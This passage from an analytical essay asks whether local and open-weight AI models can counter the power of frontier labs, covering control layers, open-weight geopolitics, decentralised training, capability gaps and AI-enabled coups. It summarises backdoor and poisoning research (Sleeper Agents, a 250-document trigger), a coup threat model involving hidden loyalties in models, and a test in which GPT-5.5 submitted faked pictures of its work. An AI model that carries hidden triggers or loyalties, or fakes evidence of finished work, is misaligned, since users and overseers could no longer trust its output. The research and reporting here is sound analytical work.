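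The coordinator is harder to make small. It needs some of the broad knowledge that small models lack to decide what a vague brief requires and to detect when two specialists' answers do not fit together. Scale Labs examined failed projects from the index's first round and found that 36% were incomplete and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A team of specialists could easily make more mistakes of that kind, because each is given only part of the project.

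Much then depends on checking. If the model that gets 90% of its steps right has a checker that catches every mistake and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the model finishes 82% of its 20-step jobs instead of 12%. If the checker catches only half of the mistakes, the model finishes 32%. A group of small models could therefore do very well at programming, where software tests catch many errors with little effort, and much worse where checking takes as much skill as doing the work.

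In the July tests of the Remote Labor Index, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model could have discovered the fakery. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, according to Xinzhiyuan. Chat replies are much easier to judge than 3D models, but the result is still a reason for some caution about the chat scores in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' study.

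Large models can work in teams too. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* found that switching between two frontier models with different strengths worked better than using either alone. Belova and colleagues also argue partly from diminishing returns to ever-larger general models, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in 13 months. Their societies of small models might still give many people good expert help on their own devices. But they seem less likely to catch up with the frontier, because whoever has the better models can organise those into a society too.

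### What is left for the frontier?

Lovins had little reason to worry about the tasks that really needed electricity, because they were a small and shrinking share of energy use and existing dams could supply much of the electricity for them. Being the best at those tasks, such as lighting offices or smelting metal, also gave nobody power over other people.

The tasks that small local systems cannot do may be few and still matter more than all the rest. Counting queries gives a request for a recipe the same weight as a request to find a flaw in a bank's software. On its page, Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for finance, scientific research and experiments that improve machine-learning systems, and the last of these could help a developer extend its lead. Anthropic also reports there that a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of the known security flaws in one test. Security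 teams must apply to Anthropic for access to its advanced cyber capabilities. The company has good reasons to be careful with such a tool, but this means a private firm chooses who may use it.

Many of these tasks are competitive, so a model's usefulness depends on how good other people's models are. Heating is different, because a house needs the same amount of heat whatever boiler the neighbours have. A trader, hacker or general whose model was good enough last year may lose to someone with a better one this year. Local models can therefore keep improving without making their users any safer from people who have the best systems.

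The share of work left to large systems also may not shrink, as Lovins expected it to in energy. In October 2025, AI could do almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Thirteen months later, one frontier model could do two-fifths of them, so people might depend on its developer for a large new group of tasks. Small models may later take over this work, as they have taken over much of everyday chat, but by then frontier systems will probably be doing other new kinds of work.

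Handling everyday tasks still gives a company power, though of a more ordinary kind. A company that handles people's letters, plans and private worries can raise its prices, change the product or sell the records, as Character.AI's users discovered. Small models can already do much of that work, so they could reduce people's dependence on such companies now, even if they do little about the advantage of whoever holds the strongest systems.

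## Who controls an AI system that runs on its user's own machine?

When a model runs on its user's own computer, no hosting company can change the service or sell the user's chats, but the user still depends on other suppliers. Owners of solar panels learned that a company abroad could switch off their inverters, and a local AI system has more suppliers than a solar roof does.

### One office, seven layers

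Suppose an accountancy firm with six employees runs GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on an Apple desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested this combination of model and computer. The firm uses the model to read invoices, draft letters and search clients' files.

| Layer of control | Who decides | What the firm can refuse | What the firm keeps if the supplier disappears |
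|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple designs them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan | A newer machine | The machine, until it breaks |
| Training | OpenAI chooses the data and the method | This model, in favour of another | The finished model, but no means of repeating the training |
| Weights | The firm, once it has downloaded them | Any change to them | A working model |
| Licence | OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a permissive licence | Later models with stricter terms | The right to use, modify and share the model |
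| Updates | OpenAI decides whether to publish a successor | Any of them | The old model, with its old knowledge |
| Software tools | The programmers who maintain them | Updates, or one tool in favour of a rival | The installed copy, without security fixes |
| Connected services | Each service's owner | The connection | Nothing from that service |

The firm is independent because it holds the weights. OpenAI cannot raise the price, read the clients' files or withdraw the model, as it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If OpenAI closed, the desktop would still read invoices. OpenAI also cannot revoke the model's Apache licence while the firm keeps to its conditions. Some licences are stricter, such as Meta's for Llama 4, which requires companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask for permission, and excludes companies based in the European Union.

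A user's machine will keep working, but other people's decisions affect the price and availability of the next one. In December 2025 the memory manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand in order to supply data centres, so a small office now competes with the hyperscalers for parts. Governments can also intervene. The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best gaming card to China in 2023, and some American politicians have since proposed remote kill switches for chips. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

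The programs that run local models are mostly open-source, so if one group of maintainers gives up, another can take over. But a firm that runs a model locally has to handle its own security, which a hosting company would otherwise do. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly accessible computers running Ollama, a popular program for local models. Many owners had probably exposed them by mistake.

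The firm has the least control over the outside services its assistant connects to. Microsoft closed its Bing search interface to outside programs in August 2025 and directed customers to a product in its own cloud. A local assistant that relied on the interface could still draft a letter but could no longer search the web. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. An accountant's agent would need access to the bank, the tax office and the email provider. The more an assistant does through such services, the more its usefulness depends on companies that can refuse it access.

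### Who supplies the next model?

GPT-OSS-120B's training data includes almost nothing about events after June 2024, so the model lacks information about later changes to tax rates. The accountants can type in the new rates. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, for instance on their own letters, but they can't make its successor.

So far, other people have kept making newer models and giving them away. The best of these trail the best closed models by about four months, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The supply depends on a few companies continuing to find such releases worthwhile. OpenAI released no open-weight language model in the six years before GPT-OSS. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and once the best-known advocate of open models, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to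 be careful about what it released.

If a developer stops publishing new models, the accountants keep the one they have. They would feel the loss gradually, as competitors with newer models worked faster or made fewer mistakes, and they would have time to look for another supplier. The developer therefore has much less power over them than a gas company has over a household in January, though that power grows if all the suppliers stop at once.

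### Is local AI soft?

Local AI fails Lovins's first requirement, that a soft technology run on renewable flows. Unlike sunlight, a model's weights have to be produced, in a training run that often costs many millions of dollars. Published weights do resemble sunlight in that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. But they are more like solar panels, most of which come from a few factories and then work for decades without further help from the manufacturer.

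Local AI partly meets the ease-of-use criterion. Anyone who can type can use it, and it would pass Lovins's pocket-calculator test because its owner controls it. However, a calculator has one job, and its owner can check the answers. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, and neither the owner of a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model nor OpenAI itself can find out what it has learned by reading those parameters. Researchers can identify some of the concepts inside a model, but they cannot produce a complete list of what it will do. The owner therefore controls whether the model runs, and on what, but cannot predict all of its behaviour.

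Local AI matches the scale and quality of the task well, since a desktop model suits an office's letters. It also partly matches the task's location, because confidential files can stay in the building, though a data centre would use less energy for the same work.

Local AI does badly on the remaining feature, diversity, because its very many machines run few models. SentinelOne and Censys found that the most common models on the exposed computers came from the same three families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. Saad-Falcon and colleagues took their main 2025 local models from only four families, made by Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and IBM.

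### What do millions of copies have in common?

Suppose 10,000 firms use AI to check invoices, and a new kind of fake invoice has a 1% chance of fooling each system. If the systems fail independently, about 100 firms will pay. If all 10,000 run the same weights in the same way, the fake will probably fool either nearly all of them or nearly none. The average loss is the same in both cases, but when the systems are identical, a criminal can download the model, try different fakes at home until one works, and then send it to all the firms.

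Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance alone would produce a match 33% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text.

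Copies can also share behaviour that nobody has noticed. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that a leading open-weight model contains a deliberately planted trigger.

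A real model has shown a milder version. The security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and asked it to write programs. With neutral prompts, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. A customer who tested the model only with ordinary prompts would not have found the increase.

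A model's political slant also comes with its weights. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre has an obvious interest in that result, and American models have their own leanings. In 2024 David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 chat models and found that most of the models were left of centre, although other researchers have shown that such results can change with the wording of the questions.

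An owner can retrain a model to correct a known slant. Early in 2025 Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to discuss them, and published the new weights. Users of a hosted model would have had to wait for its developer to make the change. Downloaded weights also stay the same unless someone modifies them, so a test result remains true of every unmodified copy, whereas a hosted assistant can acquire a new slant overnight, as Grok did in May 2025.

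Hosted AI is no more diverse than local copies of one model, since hundreds of millions of people may share the same hosted model. A hosting company can fix a flaw for all its customers in an afternoon, but each owner of a local copy has to hear about the flaw and install the new version. Local deployment therefore spreads control over the model, but the copies still share its flaws, and repairs may take longer.

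### Who makes open-weight models, and who uses them?

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the models of DeepSeek and Zhipu. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that in the year to August 2025, Chinese companies' models received 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face and American companies' models 15.8%. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and community groups, many of whom adapt or compress a company's model. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times and one copy may serve a million people.

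Usage has changed in a similar way. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers buy access to many hosted models. In December 2025, it and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed OpenRouter's traffic and found that Chinese open-weight models had grown from 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025. These customers were using open weights on somebody else's machines, so they still needed a host, though they could easily change it.

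In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China began investigating why American companies had adopted Chinese open-weight models. Their November report used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. According to Smalley (2026), the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The committees found that the models appealed to companies because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model could match them on both price and performance.

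A company can depend on one supplier to train its AI model and another to keep it running, as Airbnb does. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US-based provider's infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one, so Alibaba cannot cut Airbnb off by closing an account.

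The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which became so common in rural networks that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The headline on the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes American companies as becoming "addicted". The comparison with telephone equipment fits the downloaded models poorly, because network equipment needs software updates from its maker, whereas Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep answering guests if Alibaba cut off every foreign customer.

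A developer has more control over its next model than over copies already running on users' machines. Garbarino and Moolenaar report that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If terms tightened or access were restricted, companies that had built their products around one family of models might have to pay or spend months replacing it. They might not know they depended on it, because developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

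The chairmen also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American frontier models and reproduce their abilities. If so, some free models depend on the closed systems they compete with, and they might improve more slowly if those systems became harder to copy. The committees first recommend building an American alternative. Congress had already advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The American and Chinese governments now both treat free models as a way to gain influence abroad, so new ones may continue to appear for a while.

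### Can openness leave the large firms' power intact?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. Their article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, notes that some developers who call their systems open publish the data, code and weights, while others publish only the weights, under a restrictive licence. At its best, openness lets outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it.

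Open models do not give their users the other resources they would need to compete. Widder and colleagues examined data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. A start-up can download Llama for free, but to serve many customers it still has to rent chips, often from one of the hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute. Openness can even strengthen a large company. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the free frameworks most researchers used to learn to build models. Outside programmers improved both for free, and their work fitted easily into the two companies' own systems. Widder and colleagues added that companies invoke openness when they lobby against regulation.

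Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had made a more favourable case for openness earlier that year, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that open weights spread one important power, that of deciding what a model may do. Anyone who holds the weights can change which questions the model refuses, a choice the developer of a closed model makes for all its users. Kapoor and colleagues also expected open models to reduce dependence on a single model and make some markets more competitive, though they accepted that training would remain expensive.

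Events since then support both sides. When DeepSeek's cheap open-weight model became popular in January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, so an open model from outside the American industry could at least alarm the industry's investors. But DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia's chips, and by July Nvidia was the first company worth $4 trillion. The owners of the computing power did very well while the price of using AI fell.

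The two arguments are mostly about different people. Widder and colleagues are right that a downloaded model gives the accountants no say in who builds the next one, but Kapoor and colleagues are also right that it gives them a good deal of control over the one they have. The accountants have the right to keep it even when the developer would prefer to sell them something else, a right that Character.AI users did not have.

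### Can many people train a model together?

Control of training would pass to users if they could pool their computers. Training normally happens in one place because the machines have to exchange data constantly. Each machine uses a different batch of text to calculate how to adjust the weights, and they combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. A model with 671 billion weights needs about 235,000 such rounds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

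The main solution is to exchange adjustments less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the same new version. This cuts communication by a factor of 500 with a small loss of quality, and compressing the changes cuts it further. But the copies diverge while they train separately, so the method becomes less efficient as more sites join. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre.

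*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed training run open to anyone with suitable hardware. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, compressed more than 146-fold. Because strangers might cheat or submit useless work, a program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose which to include.

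The table compares four runs. A token is a word or part of a word. The last column assumes six arithmetic operations for each weight, for each token, which is a standard approximation.

| Model | Organiser | Weights (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Who could take part | Computing (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 | 1.0 | Approved participants | 0.06 |
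| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 | 1.2 | Approved participants | 0.29 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 | 1.1 | Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips | 0.48 |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 | 0.5 | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 0.03 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a widely used exam for language models, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, then still in training, ended up at about that level. Decentralised runs had been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

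Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training runs will catch up with the frontier this decade, because somebody has to supply the machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. That would be far larger than any decentralised run to date, but still well behind the frontier. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* suggests another limit. After Consilience showed that large-scale training over the internet worked, the company began training several new models in parallel, because it wanted useful models as well as proof of the method.

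### Who runs a decentralised run?

The participants who trained Covenant-72B used servers with eight B200 chips, and each server costs several hundred thousand dollars. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round. They shared their changes to the model through storage owned by the American company Cloudflare, and the project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency.

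Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the network from behind a committee of three, an arrangement Dare called "decentralization theatre". Dare also accused Steeves of cutting off Covenant's payments. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a far larger model on Bittensor, without the team that had built the network's best one.

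The dispute resembles the one over German wind farms, where villagers held the votes but a developer could still run the company. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) advocates using blockchains to counter the centralisation of AI, but acknowledges that a blockchain does not guarantee decentralisation, which depends on its design and governance.

Pluralis-8B came closer to a project for ordinary owners. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained it over 40 days at 63% of a data centre's efficiency. Their software split the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no machine needed enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis still ran the services that admitted participants, monitored the run and saved its progress.

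The split also means that no participant holds the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues see this as an advantage, because contributors could share the income from a model that nobody can copy. It would be a drawback for the accountants, who could own a share of such a model but could not keep a working copy if the network closed or changed its rules. Owning the training collectively could therefore leave them without the independence that downloaded weights provide.

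Large companies can use the same methods to spread training over their own sites. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it had achieved in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would let a developer draw on several power grids. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a hyperscaler that trains across its own clusters from a community that trains over the internet with no central control. Spreading training over a dozen data centres does not make it a soft path if they all have one owner, and the same is true of solar plants in the desert.

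Another way to open the training layer is to train in the usual way but publish everything. Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena, began training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026, and Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the model's design, data and predicted results are public. By the same approximation, counting only the 23 billion weights the model uses for each token, the planned run takes about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B. Anyone with enough chips could repeat the run, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the training of GPT-OSS-120B. Marin got its own chips through a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

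## Can many small systems balance a few large ones?

An accountancy firm that runs its own model has less to fear from its supplier, but it may still have reason to fear a rival, a thief or a litigant with a better model. Holding the weights doesn't protect it from them. A home heating system keeps a house warm whatever the neighbours own, but power over other people depends on how one side's tools compare with the other's.

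Suppose both parties to a lawsuit use AI to search a million documents for helpful evidence. If both systems become twice as good, each party is better informed but neither is more likely to win. If only one system improves, the other party is worse off, even though its own system hasn't changed. Elections, cyber-attacks and wars are contests too. Translating a letter is more like heating a house, because the benefit doesn't depend on how good other people's systems are. In a contest, the value of a small system depends on how far it trails the large ones and on whether the owners of small systems can act together.

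### How many months behind?

The most recent estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on an index of AI capability and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. These figures rise by one each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier.

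Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average for January to May 2026, which smooths out such jumps. But the test was lenient, because Epoch AI counted an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled data. When the open model's main score had to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

The gap is wider in hacking. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that ranks highest among open models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

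Most households also have to use smaller models than these. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The lag for a household may therefore be closer to a year than to three months.

These comparisons leave out models that the laboratories have but do not sell. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber-attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic, describes it as the first model able to do so. If a laboratory uses a model privately for two months before releasing it, an open model that seems three months behind is five months behind that laboratory. Public tests also make the gap look smaller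 than it is. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests.

### What is a four-month lead worth?

Whether a four-month lead is large or small depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's capability is 2^(lag/doubling time) times the follower's.

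The evaluation group METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed this length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks and show some abilities still growing exponentially. If task length doubles every four months, a leader that is four months ahead can complete tasks twice as long as its follower can. If progress sped up until the length doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 16 times as long.

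| Lag | Which models | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Best open model, December 2026 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | Best open models, average for early 2026 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | Best American open model, December 2026 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | Models for a consumer graphics card, at worst | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

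Only the four-month doubling time comes from measurements, and it seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The task lengths are much less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Power also doesn't grow in proportion to task length. For example, an army whose software can plan a two-week operation is not twice as likely to win as one whose software can plan a one-week operation.

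Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about open models. From METR's data, Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which together give a ratio of only 1.74. It estimates a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and other evidence does not show the gap closing so steadily. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026.

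### How much compute do the frontier laboratories use?

Better methods can spread through published papers and models, but a competitor who learns the method still needs chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain because the estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million.

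Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power capacity into an estimate of 1.74 million chips, using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling at the time. A check based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies largely on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

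Together the five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 16 million were in operation worldwide, so the five used just under 40% of the total. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open-weight models. The world total excludes ordinary laptops and phones.

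The laboratories' share of the world's compute has been growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If a laboratory's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third each year and doubles in about 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln(4/3)). Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15% to 20% of the total. A 20% share would become 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8.

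The two companies could not keep growing at this rate for much more than five and a half years, because by then they would be using every AI chip in the world. As they approached that limit, their growth would have to slow unless chip production sped up, and the industry is already spending close to $1 trillion a year. Meanwhile, they can take over capacity from others. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

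A company with a growing share of compute uses only part of it to extend its lead. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, some of them small businesses that used it to compete with larger ones. The other half went into research and training, where being ahead can help a company get further ahead.

### Could AI research widen the gap?

If AI systems help develop their successors, the laboratory with the best system may improve fastest. Newsroom America reported that METR published a heavily redacted study in November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

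Whether AI widens the gap by speeding up development depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, capability doubles every four months, and AI then doubles the leader's speed but not the followers'. Over the next year the leader makes 24 months' worth of progress and the followers make 12. The gap grows from four months' worth of progress to 16, and the leader goes from twice as capable as the followers to 16 times as capable. If the followers' speed also doubles, the leader stays twice as capable and its lead shrinks to two months.

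Followers will probably get some of the benefit, since they can use released models in their own research, though not models that developers keep private. So far the leaders do not appear to be pulling away, judging by the lags at release that Raschka reports. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and the two latest Kimi models were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026.

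Progress at the frontier may also be speeding up. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index in November, up from the previous record of 169 and above the trend for recent models, though Epoch AI cautions that this is one data point. METR's tests suggest one reason why AI has not yet taken over the whole research process. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models are better at writing code, which a computer can check, than at deciding which research is worth doing. If they get better at choosing research, the gap could widen quickly.

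### Who wins a contest between unequal sides?

The economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled conflict with a formula. If one side has strength x and the other has strength y, the first side's chance of winning is x^m/(x^m + y^m). The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. When m is 1, a side with 60% of the strength wins 60% of the time. When m is higher, the stronger side wins more often.

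Suppose the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of AI compute, were on one side and everyone else, with 29%, was on the other. The large side would win 71% of the time if m were 1, 86% if m were 2 and 94% if m were 3. A more decisive contest therefore hurts the small side as much as a much larger gap in compute would.

This calculation assumes that each side is united. That overstates the power of the small holders, because ten thousand accountancy firms do not act as one, while a single company can direct a whole data centre. It also overstates the unity of the large holders, since Google and Microsoft are competitors. The next table shows how much this assumption matters.

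| Situation | Small holders' chance if m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides are united | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| The large side commits only half its strength | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| The large side splits into five equal rivals | 29% | 45% | 63% |
| The small side splits into 1,000 equal holders | 29% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |

In the last two rows, several competitors fight for one prize, and each one's chance is its strength to the power m, divided by the sum of all competitors' strengths to the power m. If m is 3, dividing the large side among five rivals raises the small holders' chance from 6% to 63%, because their combined strength, 29% of the total, is then about twice that of any one rival. If the small holders split up instead, they have practically no chance. On these assumptions, rivalry among the large holders protects the small ones more than a modest increase in the small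 holders' strength would.

The row in which the large side holds back has some support in theory. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer showed that the poorer side in a conflict often puts a larger share of its resources into fighting, because it has less to lose by neglecting other work. A hyperscaler needs most of its chips to serve customers, so it could not easily use them all against an opponent.

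Nobody has measured m for AI, and it surely varies by task. An advantage in covert persuasion may count for little, since eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved opinion in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Being better at finding software flaws could be decisive if the first side to find one can disable the other. Compute is also a rough measure of strength, and the 29% includes large cloud companies and Chinese firms as well as small owners. Households and small offices are therefore weaker than the table suggests.

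### Would distributed AI stop a coup?

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out. Some members climbed the fence to get in. The members present voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

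In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this kind of protection, because a very small group might not need anyone else's consent if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to the person in charge. Someone at an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, which later models might inherit if AI systems help build their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, planning and hacking, and use it before anyone else had anything comparable.

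Widespread ownership of AI would help most against the risk that plotters have exclusive access to the best systems. If journalists, judges and opposition parties had systems almost as good, they would be better at spotting preparations for a coup and planning a response. But timing matters more in a coup than in ordinary politics, and open models that catch up three months after a coup would be too late to help against it.

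Distributed AI would not restore the soldiers' power to refuse orders. The commander in Seoul mattered because Yoon's plan depended on his obedience, and Britain's coal miners had influence because others needed them. A citizen running a good model on a laptop receives no orders to refuse, and switching the laptop off would not stop a government drone. A private machine may make its owner more capable without making the people in power depend more on the owner.

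Davidson and colleagues' proposals resemble the separation of powers more than the soft path. They want several independent bodies to have access to the most advanced AI capabilities, armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person to direct a large part of a country's military AI. They also propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. If the training and audits worked, AI systems would provide some of the protection that soldiers' reluctance to join a coup provides today.

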